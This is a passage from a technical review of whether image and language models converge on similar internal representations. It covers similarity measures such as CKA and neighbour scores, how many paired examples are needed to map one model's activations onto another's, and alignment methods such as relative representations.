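$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\, \text{PR}_B}}{m-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} K)^2}{\lVert K \rVert_F^2},$$

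where $K$ is the matrix of inner products between a layer's centred activations. PR, the *participation ratio*, measures effective dimension, and equals the number of directions when the variation is spread evenly over them. Some layers have a much higher effective dimension than others, so their chance level is much higher too. When the analysis takes a maximum over layers, the threshold follows the highest chance level anywhere in the two networks. The layers that set the threshold need not be the ones with the best observed score.

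Suppose a smaller model's best CKA with some vision model is 0.50 and its threshold is 0.20, while a larger model's best is 0.60 and its threshold is 0.45. Calibration turns these scores into 0.38 and 0.27, so the smaller model now scores higher. The neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

Shi and colleagues tested the argument on four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

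| Language-model family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold, but disappeared or reversed in the other three families. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families.

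This weakens the case against global convergence but doesn't establish that it happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. One prediction also failed, because calibrating every pair of layers before taking the maximum still reversed the LLaMA-1 trend. The trends are also sensitive to preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activation values before scaling each vector to unit length. With clipping, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score, after subtracting the average score for shuffled data. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the trend that both sides accept can depend on whether extreme values are clipped.

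### Relations and distances

CKA is more global than the neighbour score and more sensitive to exact distances, so either difference could explain why their trends diverge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the two. It linked all 1,024 inputs in each model by a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input to every other. The share of links that two trees have in common is a global score that ignores exact distances. This score rose with model size much as the neighbour score did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs of models.

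They then weighted each shared link by how closely the two models agreed on its length, after putting the distances on a common scale:

$$w = \exp\left( -\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau} \right).$$

Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance. If a link is 10% longer in one model than in the other, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$. At $\tau = 0.1$, the tree score was 35% of its unweighted value and the neighbour score was 39%. A stricter test necessarily lowers the scores, but they also rose less steeply with model size. You et al. concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

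The global half of this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links two trees shared, so the tree score mostly repeats a neighbour score with $k = 1$. The remaining shared links, which join separate clusters, were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but did not clearly become more common with size.

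Two models' distances could disagree for a harmless reason, such as one model stretching long distances more than the other. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any increasing curve. For the typical pair of models, the curve explained at most 0.12% more of the discrepancy than the line. Vision and language models therefore differ because they place particular inputs differently, not because one stretches the whole scale.

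### Coarse categories and fine detail

An input's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 are the closest 1%, which is not very close. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles among its neighbours because the collection has nothing more similar. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbours in a vision model can be cars in the same pose, while those in a language model are captions about the same make of car, so the two sets differ even though both are reasonable.

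Koepke and colleagues measured this by keeping the 1,024 queries and enlarging the collection searched for neighbours. With 15 million candidates, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. Agreement stayed stable when they set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 inputs, which is closer to a broad category than to a neighbourhood. They also found that agreement stopped rising with language ability in recent models, and that neither stronger language models nor richer captions produced fine-grained alignment. This suggests that what Gröger and colleagues called local agreement is agreement about coarse categories.

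Shi and colleagues object that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances in a larger collection, so the two scores measure agreement at different scales. That is correct, but it is compatible with the finding that vision and language models agree at the coarse scale and hardly at all at the fine one. Their own measurements on 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs show the same decline, though its size depends on the models. For vision–language pairs, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, about 9% of its original value. At the median rates of decline they report, two vision models would retain about 42% of their original score, and two copies of a small language model trained from different random seeds would retain about 96%.

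Coarse agreement can still be enough for some translations, such as Schnaus and colleagues' sorting of photographs into ten classes. It is enough to map a broad concept such as "vehicle", but the other network may have nothing that matches the difference between two car models.

### Learned similarity and inherited similarity

Networks could also resemble each other because they share an architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They computed raw linear CKA on the activations at each problem's last token and averaged it over all 91 pairs of models. The average was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for randomly initialised versions. Usama and Chang infer that transformers start out similar because of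 their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis implies.

Some of the 0.864 could be due to chance. By Shi and colleagues' formula, two unrelated networks with 4,096 independent coordinates would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions, which would lower that chance level, but the amount can't be determined from an uncalibrated score. The neighbour score is more informative because its chance level here is around 0.01. It was also higher for the untrained models (0.592) than for the trained ones (0.435), so different untrained transformers do tend to place the same problems close together. This is plausibly because their activations still depend on the length and wording of the text, which differ between the four sources of problems.

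The result depends on the choice of layers, and Usama and Chang don't state which ones the two averages cover. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.944 between trained models at middle layers, above the untrained average. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. CKA between trained models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. A comparison confined to the middle layers might therefore favour the trained models.

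The comparison shows that a high raw CKA between two trained models is not by itself evidence that they learned the same things. It doesn't show that the similarity of trained models is left over from their architecture. Training could replace an initial similarity based on text length with a weaker one based on meaning, and the total score would fall even though the models had learned something in common. Distinguishing these possibilities would require comparing trained and untrained models at the same layers, after removing the effects of length and format.

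Bangachev and colleagues provide evidence that part of the similarity is learned. They ranked English words by frequency and compared language models with text-embedding models on successive groups of 500 words. The models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The drop in agreement was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is a word's frequency, and the error of an average depends on sample size in the same way. The pattern persisted among words that every model treats as a single token, and within single parts of speech. Architecture alone doesn't obviously explain it, since an untrained network has had no more exposure to common words than to rare ones.

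### Two explanations of convergence

Bangachev and colleagues interpret alignment as the result of shared attributes. In their model, an input $X$ has a short list of attributes, such as "red", "vehicle" and "outdoors", written as a vector $Z(X)$ of zeros and ones. A network represents it as

$$f(X) = A\,(Z(X) \odot M(X)) + \eta .$$

The columns of $A$ are the network's directions for the attributes, $M(X)$ gives the strength of each attribute, $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and $\eta$ is noise. The list $Z(X)$ is the same for every network, but everything else may differ. Two inputs have a large inner product when they share many attributes, provided that each input has few attributes, the attributes' directions are nearly orthogonal, their strengths lie within fixed bounds and the noise is small. Under these conditions, networks would agree on close neighbours but could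 disagree on exact distances, as Gröger and colleagues observed. If the strengths also agreed across networks, a linear map taking each attribute's direction in one network to its direction in the other would approximately translate between them.

To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few learned features. Neighbour scores were usually higher for these features than for the original activations, especially between images and text. But the model assumes the common list of attributes, so it cannot explain why networks would come to share it. The experiments show that the learned features of different networks are related far more closely than chance would predict, but not that they are the same.

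In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that a hard task has few solutions, so two networks that solve it with no spare capacity must resemble each other. Their theorems concern networks built from units such as the ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so its output has a kink where the input crosses zero. An invertible affine map can stretch or mix the units but cannot remove a kink. If an affine map relates two networks both before and after a layer of ReLUs, the kinks must coincide, and each unit needed for the task in one network must match a unit in the other, up to scale. If the task requires at least 300 such units in a layer of 400, at least three quarters of the layer will match.

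A second theorem assumes an affine map between the two networks only at the last layer compared, rather than at every layer. If no layer contains redundant units, the earlier layers then match too, except for parameter settings that have probability zero. In a transformer, the theorem implies that an affine map relates the running sums of activations, but not that their individual coordinates match. Carrying probes and steering directions from one language model to another requires this kind of affine relation.

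The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Large trained networks usually have more parameters than they need, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training avoids the exceptional settings. The theorem also assumes that the two networks agree at the last layer, which is natural for two classifiers with the same labels but not for an image model and a language model. In the approximate version, errors can also grow from the last layer back to earlier ones. The bound contains the squared error, so if each layer doubled the error, ten layers would multiply that square by about a million.

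The theory clarifies the dispute over CKA. Duplicating units also changes CKA, but an affine map can remove this difference exactly. Simple maps between networks could therefore exist even if global convergence as measured by CKA turned out to be an artefact.

### How much of the premise survives

The evidence suggests that image and language models represent broad categories similarly but share very few finer distinctions. Better models have tended to match more closely, but that trend depends on preprocessing and may have levelled off. It is still unclear whether the overall arrangement of inputs also converges. If one network lacks the finer distinctions, more paired examples will not recover them.

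Convergence looks stronger between two language models. Usama and Chang's trained models shared 43.5% of their nearest neighbours, although mixing four kinds of problem probably made agreement easier. Copies of one model with different seeds keep nearly all their agreement at finer scales. But these networks share an architecture, much of their training text, or both, so their agreement is the weakest evidence on whether the concepts come from the world itself.

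## How many examples a map needs in theory

Even if two networks have learned the same concepts and a simple map relates their activations, translating between them is easy only if a few examples are enough to find that map. In the most favourable case, model B's activations are an exact rotation of model A's, so their CKA is 1 and their Procrustes distance is 0. Even then, at a width of 4,096, recovering the whole rotation from paired inputs alone takes thousands of pairs. It takes fewer if the activations span few directions, or if unpaired inputs reveal enough about the shape of each space.

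### Counting unknowns

The counts in this section are calculated from linear algebra, not experimental results. They assume no noise and inputs in general position, so each new activation adds a direction that the earlier ones did not span, until none remain.

An affine map between two spaces of width $d$ has $d^2 + d$ unknown numbers, and each pair supplies $d$ equations. Determining the map therefore takes $d + 1$ pairs, or 4,097 at a width of 4,096.

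A rotation has only $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, about 8.4 million at this width compared with 16.8 million for a general matrix. That suggests half as many pairs would do, but each pair tells us less than the one before. Rotations preserve length, so the first pair supplies only $d - 1$ new numbers. The second activation must also keep its angle to the first, which leaves $d - 2$, and so on:

$$(d-1) + (d-2) + \dots + 1 = \frac{d(d-1)}{2}.$$

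The sum reaches the total only after $d - 1$ pairs, or 4,095. An unknown offset and a possible reflection each require one more pair. Knowing that the spaces are isometric therefore saves at most two pairs out of 4,097.

With fewer pairs, the map is determined in some directions and arbitrary in others. Let $S$ be the space spanned by the $n$ paired activations in model A, and let $Q$ and $Q'$ be two rotations that both fit the pairs. Then $Q^\top Q'$ leaves every vector in $S$ unchanged. Because it preserves angles, vectors perpendicular to $S$ stay perpendicular to it, but they can be rotated in any way among themselves. The pairs therefore determine the rotation on $S$. For a vector perpendicular to $S$, they determine only that its image is perpendicular to the image of $S$.

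If a concept's direction is random relative to $S$, an average of $n/d$ of its squared length lies inside $S$. With $n = 100$ pairs and a width of $d = 4{,}096$, this fraction is 2.4%, and translating only the part inside $S$ gives a vector whose cosine with the correct one is about 0.16. With 2,048 pairs, the cosine is about 0.71. Choosing pairs that vary in a particular concept would improve the translation of that concept, but not of the others.

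### Fewer directions and less noise

Activations rarely vary equally in every direction. If all of a model's activations lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace, $k$ pairs in general position are enough to determine a linear map on it, and $k + 1$ are enough for an affine map. For $k = 50$, an affine map needs 51 pairs instead of the 4,097 it would need if the activations spanned all 4,096 dimensions. The same reduction applies when model B stretches the space so much that its similarity to A is low.

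In practice, $k$ is an *effective* dimension, and different definitions give different answers. Harvey and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a continuous version of a matrix's rank, which makes it a natural candidate. But suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance and 4,095 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is then

$$\frac{1}{0.9^2 + 0.1^2/4095} \approx 1.23.$$

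Two pairs could be enough to map the dominant direction and explain most of the variance, but mapping a concept stored among the other directions might take thousands. For translation, $k$ should therefore count all the directions that the concepts use, even those with little variance.

Noise raises the number of pairs, since several are needed to average it out. Suppose that $y = Mx + \sigma z$, where $x$ and $z$ are independent standard Gaussian vectors in $k$ dimensions and $n$ is much larger than $k$. A least-squares fit of a general linear map then has an expected squared error, as a share of the signal, of about

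$$\frac{\sigma^2 k}{n}.$$

If $M$ is a rotation and we fit only rotations, the error is about $\sigma^2 (k-1)/(2n)$. The estimate of a general matrix can be wrong in $k^2$ independent ways, and noise contributes equally to each. A rotation can change slightly in only $k(k-1)/2$ of these ways and remain a rotation, so the fit discards the noise in the others. Here isometry does help, because it roughly halves the error for a given number of pairs.

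The table applies these formulas to noise with a quarter of the signal's variance ($\sigma^2 = 0.25$).

| Map | Pairs without noise | Pairs for 1% error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 4,096 directions | 4,096 | about 102,000 |
| Rotation, 4,096 directions | 4,095 | about 51,000 |
| Linear, 50 directions | 50 | about 1,250 |
| Rotation, 50 directions | 49 | about 610 |

Reducing the number of directions from 4,096 to 50 cuts the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 80, while restricting the fit to rotations halves it. If the true relation includes some stretching, even the best rotation leaves an error that more pairs can't remove.

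### Symmetry and the shape of the data

Unpaired inputs can reduce the number of pairs needed because they show how each model arranges its own activations. For example, three concepts might each be represented by a point, with the same distances between the points in both models.

If the distances are 3, 4 and 5, no pairs are needed. Each corner of the triangle has its own combination of distances, so only one matching is possible. If the distances are 5, 5 and 3, the corner between the two equal sides is recognisable, but the other two could be swapped. One pair is enough if it includes one of those two. A pair for the recognisable corner would add no information. If all three distances are 5, there are six possible matchings. The first pair reduces them to two, and the second to one.

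CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0 in all three cases, so we cannot use these scores to determine whether we need zero, one or two pairs. Ruling out reflections does not help, because a rotation in three or more dimensions can turn a triangle over. The number of pairs depends on the arrangement's *symmetries*, the ways of rearranging the points that leave every distance unchanged. We need enough pairs to exclude every symmetry except the one that leaves each point in place. For $m$ concepts at equal distances from one another, that takes $m - 1$ pairs.

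The same reasoning applies to a large cloud of activations. Suppose that two models are exactly isometric, and that their centred activations have a different variance along each of $k$ perpendicular axes. With enough unpaired inputs, we can find these axes in each model separately. The axis with the most variance in A must correspond to the axis with the most variance in B, and so on. This leaves only the sign of each axis unknown. A single noise-free pair determines all $k$ signs if the input has a non-zero component along every axis. If we have only pairs, knowing that the spaces are isometric barely reduces the number we need, but in this ideal case one pair and a large supply of unpaired inputs could replace thousands of pairs.

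The shortcut depends heavily on its assumptions. When two axes have almost the same variance, a little noise can reverse their order. And if the true map can stretch the space, the variances in A may not match those in B. Rescaling every axis in each model to a variance of 1 reduces the unknown map to a rotation, but it also erases the differences in variance that would have identified the axes. They must then be identified from some other feature of the cloud's shape, and a Gaussian cloud has none because it looks the same from every direction after rescaling.

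Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) extended the connection with symmetry to nonlinear maps in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*. They wanted to explain why networks could learn to turn pictures of handbags into shoes of a similar style without any paired examples. A map that swapped stripes and checks when turning handbags into shoes could produce equally realistic shoes and be just as reversible. They proposed that training finds the right map because it is among the simplest ones, where a map's complexity is the number of layers in the shallowest network that computes it. They then proved that the number of substantially different simplest maps is at most the number of near-symmetries of the data whose complexity is within a certain limit.

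In one example from Galanti and colleagues, the data in each space are spread evenly along a line segment. Infinitely many maps carry one segment onto the other and keep the spread even, but a network with two hidden units can represent only two of them, one that preserves the order of the points and one that reverses it. One matched pair of points, anywhere except the midpoints, would show which map is correct. Galanti and colleagues expected simple near-symmetries to be rare in natural data. If they are right, a method restricted to simple maps should need few pairs or none, although the theorem gives no method for finding those maps.

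### Matching points under noise

With noise, distances that differ slightly become as ambiguous as equal ones. Even, Ganassali and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs*, studied how much noise is tolerable when there are no known pairs. In their model, the first space contains $n$ points drawn from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions. The second contains the same points after an unknown rotation or reflection $Q$, an unknown reordering $\pi$ and some noise:

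$$y_i = Q\,x_{\pi(i)} + \sigma z_i .$$

The *Procrustes–Wasserstein problem* is to recover both $Q$ and $\pi$. Either is easy to find given the other. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) explains that known matches reduce the problem to an ordinary Procrustes fit, and a known rotation reduces it to an assignment problem, which has fast algorithms. Even and colleagues show that when both are unknown, the problem is equivalent to matching the points using only the inner products within each space. This is the triangle example with many noisy points. Its general form is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

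When the dimension is at least $2 \log n$ (22 for 40,000 points), Even and colleagues bound the share of points that the maximum-likelihood solution matches wrongly. With high probability, that share is at most the largest of three quantities: $60\sigma^2$, a fixed multiple of $d/n$, and a fixed multiple of $\log n/(d \log d)$. Almost every match is therefore correct when the noise is small, the dimension is large and there are many more points than dimensions. But once the noise variance exceeds one sixtieth of the signal's, the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The table above assumes much more noise than that, with a variance one quarter of the signal's. Matching may still be possible at such levels, because the bound gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

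In low dimensions the points are crowded together: with 10,000 points in two dimensions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is of the order of $n^{-1/d} = 0.01$. The noise must be well below that to match nearly all points correctly, and well below $n^{-2/d} = 0.0001$ to match every one. Confusing a point with a close neighbour does little harm to a translation, so Even and colleagues also measured how far each chosen match was from the true one. By that measure, both the matching and the rotation can be approximately recovered when $\sigma$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{d}$, and this limit does not become stricter as points are added.

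All these results require both spaces to contain the same points. A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction has no overall shape to identify the rotation. Only accidental irregularities in the sample can identify it, and two separate samples would not share those. Schnaus and colleagues aligned images from one half of a collection with captions from the other half, so their method had to rely on the overall shape of the two clouds.

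The methods behind these limits are also too slow to use. Even and colleagues' method for low dimensions, for example, compares a number of directions that grows exponentially with $d$. As a practical alternative, they proposed the Ping-Pong algorithm, which starts with a rough matching from an easier version of the problem, then alternates between fitting the rotation and improving the matching. Their proof that a single round matches a share $1 - \delta$ of the points requires $\sigma \le n^{-13/\delta}$. For 90% of 1,000 points, that means noise of at most $10^{-390}$. The condition is milder in high dimensions, but $\sigma$ must still shrink as a power of $n$, whereas the maximum-likelihood solution only needs it to tend to zero.

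This is a gap between what is possible and what anyone has proved about a fast algorithm, which may perform much better in practice than the proof suggests. Even and colleagues ran simulations with $\sigma$ as high as 0.34, and their algorithm generally did better than the one in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*. That earlier method matches small random batches from each space, and a pair of batches can contain no correct matches. If each batch has 50 of 10,000 points, the two batches share only 0.25 points on average.

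### What a similarity score guarantees

A high similarity score says more about probes that someone trains separately in each model than about the number of pairs needed to connect them. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds for such probes, using the same penalised readouts of random targets from which they derived CKA. Let $D^2$ be the expected squared difference between the two networks' readouts, and let $P$ be the Procrustes distance between suitably normalised activations, which runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$. With the total size of each network's activations set to 1,

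$$\frac{P^4}{R} \;\le\; D^2 \;\le\; \frac{4P^2 - P^4}{R}.$$

Here $R$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the two networks' matrices of inner products differ, and it is at least 2. If $P$ is 0.1, then $D^2$ is at most 0.02, compared with a maximum of 2. A small Procrustes distance thus implies that the best linear readouts agree on average.

The converse fails when $R$ is large. Suppose both networks share one pattern across inputs, which accounts for half of each network's variance. Each network spreads the other half evenly over 100 patterns that are absent from the other network. Then $R$ is 200, $D^2$ is 0.005 and CKA is 0.99. Yet the Procrustes distance is 1, because half of each network's variance has no counterpart in the other. The readouts agree because the penalty on large weights makes them rely on the strongest pattern. Two noise-free pairs are enough to translate a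 concept that follows the shared pattern, but no number of pairs can translate one that depends on the unshared patterns.

Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which two networks agree most and least. In this example, the two networks have zero agreement on the least favourable target, even though their CKA is 0.99. Someone who cares about a particular concept can use that concept as the target instead of averaging over random ones, but this requires a label for every input.

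### When models must be linearly related

The calculations so far have assumed that a simple map exists. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that it must exist for a large class of models, including GPT-style language models, if two of them make identical predictions. These models assign a probability to each possible output $y$ by comparing a vector for the input with a vector for the output:

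$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big).$$

In a language model, $f(x)$ is the final activation, just before the model computes its predictions, and $g(y)$ is a learned vector for the token $y$. Now take two models with identical predictions and compare the probabilities of two tokens, $a$ and $b$. The ratio of these probabilities is the same in both models, and taking its logarithm gives

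$$\big(g'(a) - g'(b)\big)^\top f'(x) = \big(g(a) - g(b)\big)^\top f(x).$$

Each pair of tokens supplies one such equation. Collect $d$ of them, with the differences between token vectors as the columns of matrices $L'$ and $L$. Then $L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x)$, and if $L'$ and $L$ are invertible,

$$f'(x) = L'^{-\top} L^\top f(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

The map comes entirely from the token vectors, so it requires no paired inputs. But it requires $d + 1$ tokens whose identity in both models is known, the same number as the pairs needed to fit an affine map. A shared vocabulary supplies enough of them. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. The theorem allows any invertible matrix, including one that stretches the space severely, so two models with identical predictions need not have a high CKA.

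Independently trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee linearly related activations. The usual measure of the difference between predictions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from using one model's predictions when the other's are correct. They constructed pairs of models whose activations formed the same clusters in a different arrangement. As they lengthened the output vectors, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation, stayed near 0.001. This is possible because a confident model gives almost no probability to most outputs, so two models can rank those outputs completely differently with little effect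 on the KL divergence.

They saw a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on the same data. The truck cluster lay between cars and ships in one network and between cars and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. These networks had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, which probably made such rearrangements more likely. In synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations.

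*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) later gave a measure of closeness that does guarantee a nearly linear relation. It compares the models' logits, the raw scores $f(x)^\top g(y)$ from which a model computes its probabilities. If the average squared difference between two models' centred logits is small relative to the variation in the logits, a linear map must approximately relate their final activations. The KL divergence also bounds the difference in logits if every probability is at least some $\tau$, but the bound multiplies the divergence by $4(\log \tau)^2/\tau$. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, which makes the factor at least 23 million. Language models are trained to minimise a version of the KL divergence, so in practice good performance alone does not guarantee that a linear map exists.

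These theorems also concern only the final activation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cautions against extending them to intermediate layers, where probes and steering directions for sentiment tend to work best. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, for example, connected layers a little under halfway through their models.

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, give a condition under which a guarantee reaches earlier layers. Suppose that training determines a network's outputs uniquely, and that the layers after the chosen one change small distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$ in either direction. Then a rotation, reflection or shift relates the chosen layer in any two optimally trained copies of the network, with an error of at most

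$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the network. The error grows quickly, since a distortion of only 1% already makes the square root 0.14, and one of 10% makes it 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. It also seems demanding for a language model, whose later layers can discard distinctions that don't affect the next token, and so shrink some distances to almost nothing.

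Where the guarantee does hold, unpaired inputs can determine most of the rest of the map. Nelson and colleagues apply independent component analysis to each model's activations separately, to find the axes along which the activations are least Gaussian. If this succeeds, only the order and signs of the axes remain unknown. A single noise-free pair would then be enough in principle, as long as no two coordinates had the same size, because the coordinates could be matched by size. The remaining problem would be similarly small if individual units matched across networks, as Yamins and Nayebi expect in networks without spare capacity. But with thousands of coordinates, many would have nearly the same size, so even slight noise would mean more pairs were needed.

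## Fitting a map from few pairs or none

In theory, unpaired inputs can replace most of the pairs a map needs if the two models arrange their activations in similar shapes. Several methods do this, and some recover a good map from five or fifteen pairs, or from none. All of them also use about a thousand to a million other inputs per model. In some of the most striking experiments, both models had processed the same words or images, so every input had a counterpart for the method to find.

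### Translating words

The earliest of these methods translated words between languages. A *word embedding* gives each word a fixed vector, learned from the words that tend to appear near it. In 2013, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever took embeddings trained separately on two languages and a seed dictionary of known translations. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th dictionary entry in the two languages, they chose the matrix $M$ that minimises

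$$\sum_i \lVert M x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

To translate a new word, multiply its vector by $M$ and look up the nearest word in the other language.

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2017) started by fitting a map to a very small dictionary. The first map was poor, but they could still use it to translate every word in the vocabulary. They then fitted a new map to this larger dictionary and repeated the process until the map stopped improving. This can work even when many of the translations are wrong, because the correct ones are all consistent with the same map, while the errors tend to be inconsistent with one another.

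Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) fitted the map without a dictionary. They trained it against a *discriminator*, a second network trained to distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors of the target language. As the map improves and the two become harder to distinguish, the mapped vectors as a group take on the position and orientation of the real ones. The most reliable matches then serve as a dictionary for further fitting. The number of known translations needed had fallen to zero in five years, but every version still relied on large vocabularies in both languages.

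### Anchors as shared coordinates

*Relative representations*, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid fitting a map altogether. They describe each input by its similarity to a set of anchors, which are paired inputs given to both models. With all activations scaled to unit length, an input $x$ and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_N$ give the profile

$$r(x) = (x^\top a_1, \dots, x^\top a_N).$$

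If the second model's activations are a rotation $Q$ of the first model's, then $(Qx)^\top (Qa_k) = x^\top a_k$, so the profiles are identical. The two models can also differ in width, because both profiles have $N$ entries. But a profile depends only on the part of an activation that lies in the space the anchors span, so relative representations cannot recover directions outside that space.

In *Latent Functional Maps*, Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) compared relative representations with fitted maps on two English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec. They looked up each of 18,000 words from one embedding in the other and recorded the rank of the correct word. They scored each method by *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by that rank, which would be 0.5 if the correct word always came second.

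| Anchors | Relative representations | Fitted rotation | Fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Relative representations work better with up to about 150 anchors, and the rotation works better with more. This is probably because relative representations ignore directions the anchors don't cover, while a fitted rotation has to map them arbitrarily, which adds noise to every comparison. Once the anchors cover nearly all directions, the rotation has the advantage of preserving the original distances. Relative representations distort those distances because they count a direction several times if several anchors lie along it.

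The linear map's collapse at 300 anchors is probably related to the number of dimensions in the embeddings, which is usually 300 for vectors of this kind. With as many pairs as dimensions, a linear map can fit every pair exactly, including the noise, and can then be wildly wrong on new words.

Relative representations have needed far more anchors to map between images and text. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (Kordes and Dorent, 2026) cites a method called ASIF that used 1.6 million captioned images. With 10,000, ASIF correctly classified only 18% of images on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

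### Growing a small set of anchors

When pairs are scarce, a few known anchors can help to find more. Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, expanded 15 known pairs to 300, again with FastText and Word2Vec. Their procedure resembles the loop from word translation:

1. Pick 285 more words in the first embedding, and give each a random vector as its provisional partner in the second.
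2. Compute the profiles of about 20,000 words in each embedding, using all 300 anchors.
3. Match the two sets of profiles with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which finds a soft one-to-one assignment.
4. Adjust the provisional partners so that matched words have more similar profiles, and return to step 2.

After 250 rounds, the method replaces each provisional partner with the nearest real word. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.11 to 0.15 with the 15 known pairs alone and 0.99 with the expanded set. With 300 true pairs it was 0.94 to 0.98, so the method did at least as well with a twentieth as many known pairs.

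The other 20,000 words made it possible to use so few pairs. Cannistraci and colleagues shuffled them to hide the matches, but each word still had its exact counterpart in the other list. A second experiment lacked this advantage because it used English and Spanish product reviews with no known matches between them. It tested whether a classifier trained on reviews in one language could predict star ratings in the other. The F-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, was 0.41 to 0.44 with 15 pairs, 0.46 to 0.48 with the expanded set and 0.50 to 0.51 with 300 true pairs. Expanding the set gave a little over half the improvement that came from adding 285 true pairs.

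More anchors don't always produce an accurate map. With two image models and 20,000 small photographs, even 300 true pairs gave a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.27 to 0.28, and the expanded set gave 0.23 to 0.28. The photographs belong to just ten classes, so each one closely resembles many others.

### Five anchors and two thousand words

Latent functional maps need even fewer anchors. Fumero and colleagues map *functions* rather than individual activations. A function assigns a number to every input, such as its distance from a particular anchor. They first build a graph in each embedding that links every word to its 300 nearest neighbours. The graph's Laplacian is a matrix derived from these links, and each of its eigenvectors assigns a number to every word. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change most slowly from neighbour to neighbour, and the first 50 can approximate any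 smooth function with 50 coefficients.

A 50-by-50 matrix $C$ then converts coefficients in the first graph to coefficients in the second. It has 2,500 entries, compared with 90,000 for a linear map between embeddings of width 300. Let the columns of $F_X$ and $F_Y$ hold the coefficients of the distances from each anchor in the two graphs, and let $\Lambda_X$ and $\Lambda_Y$ be diagonal matrices of eigenvalues. Leaving out one further penalty, $C$ minimises

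$$\lVert C F_X - F_Y \rVert_F^2 + \alpha \lVert \Lambda_Y C - C \Lambda_X \rVert_F^2 .$$

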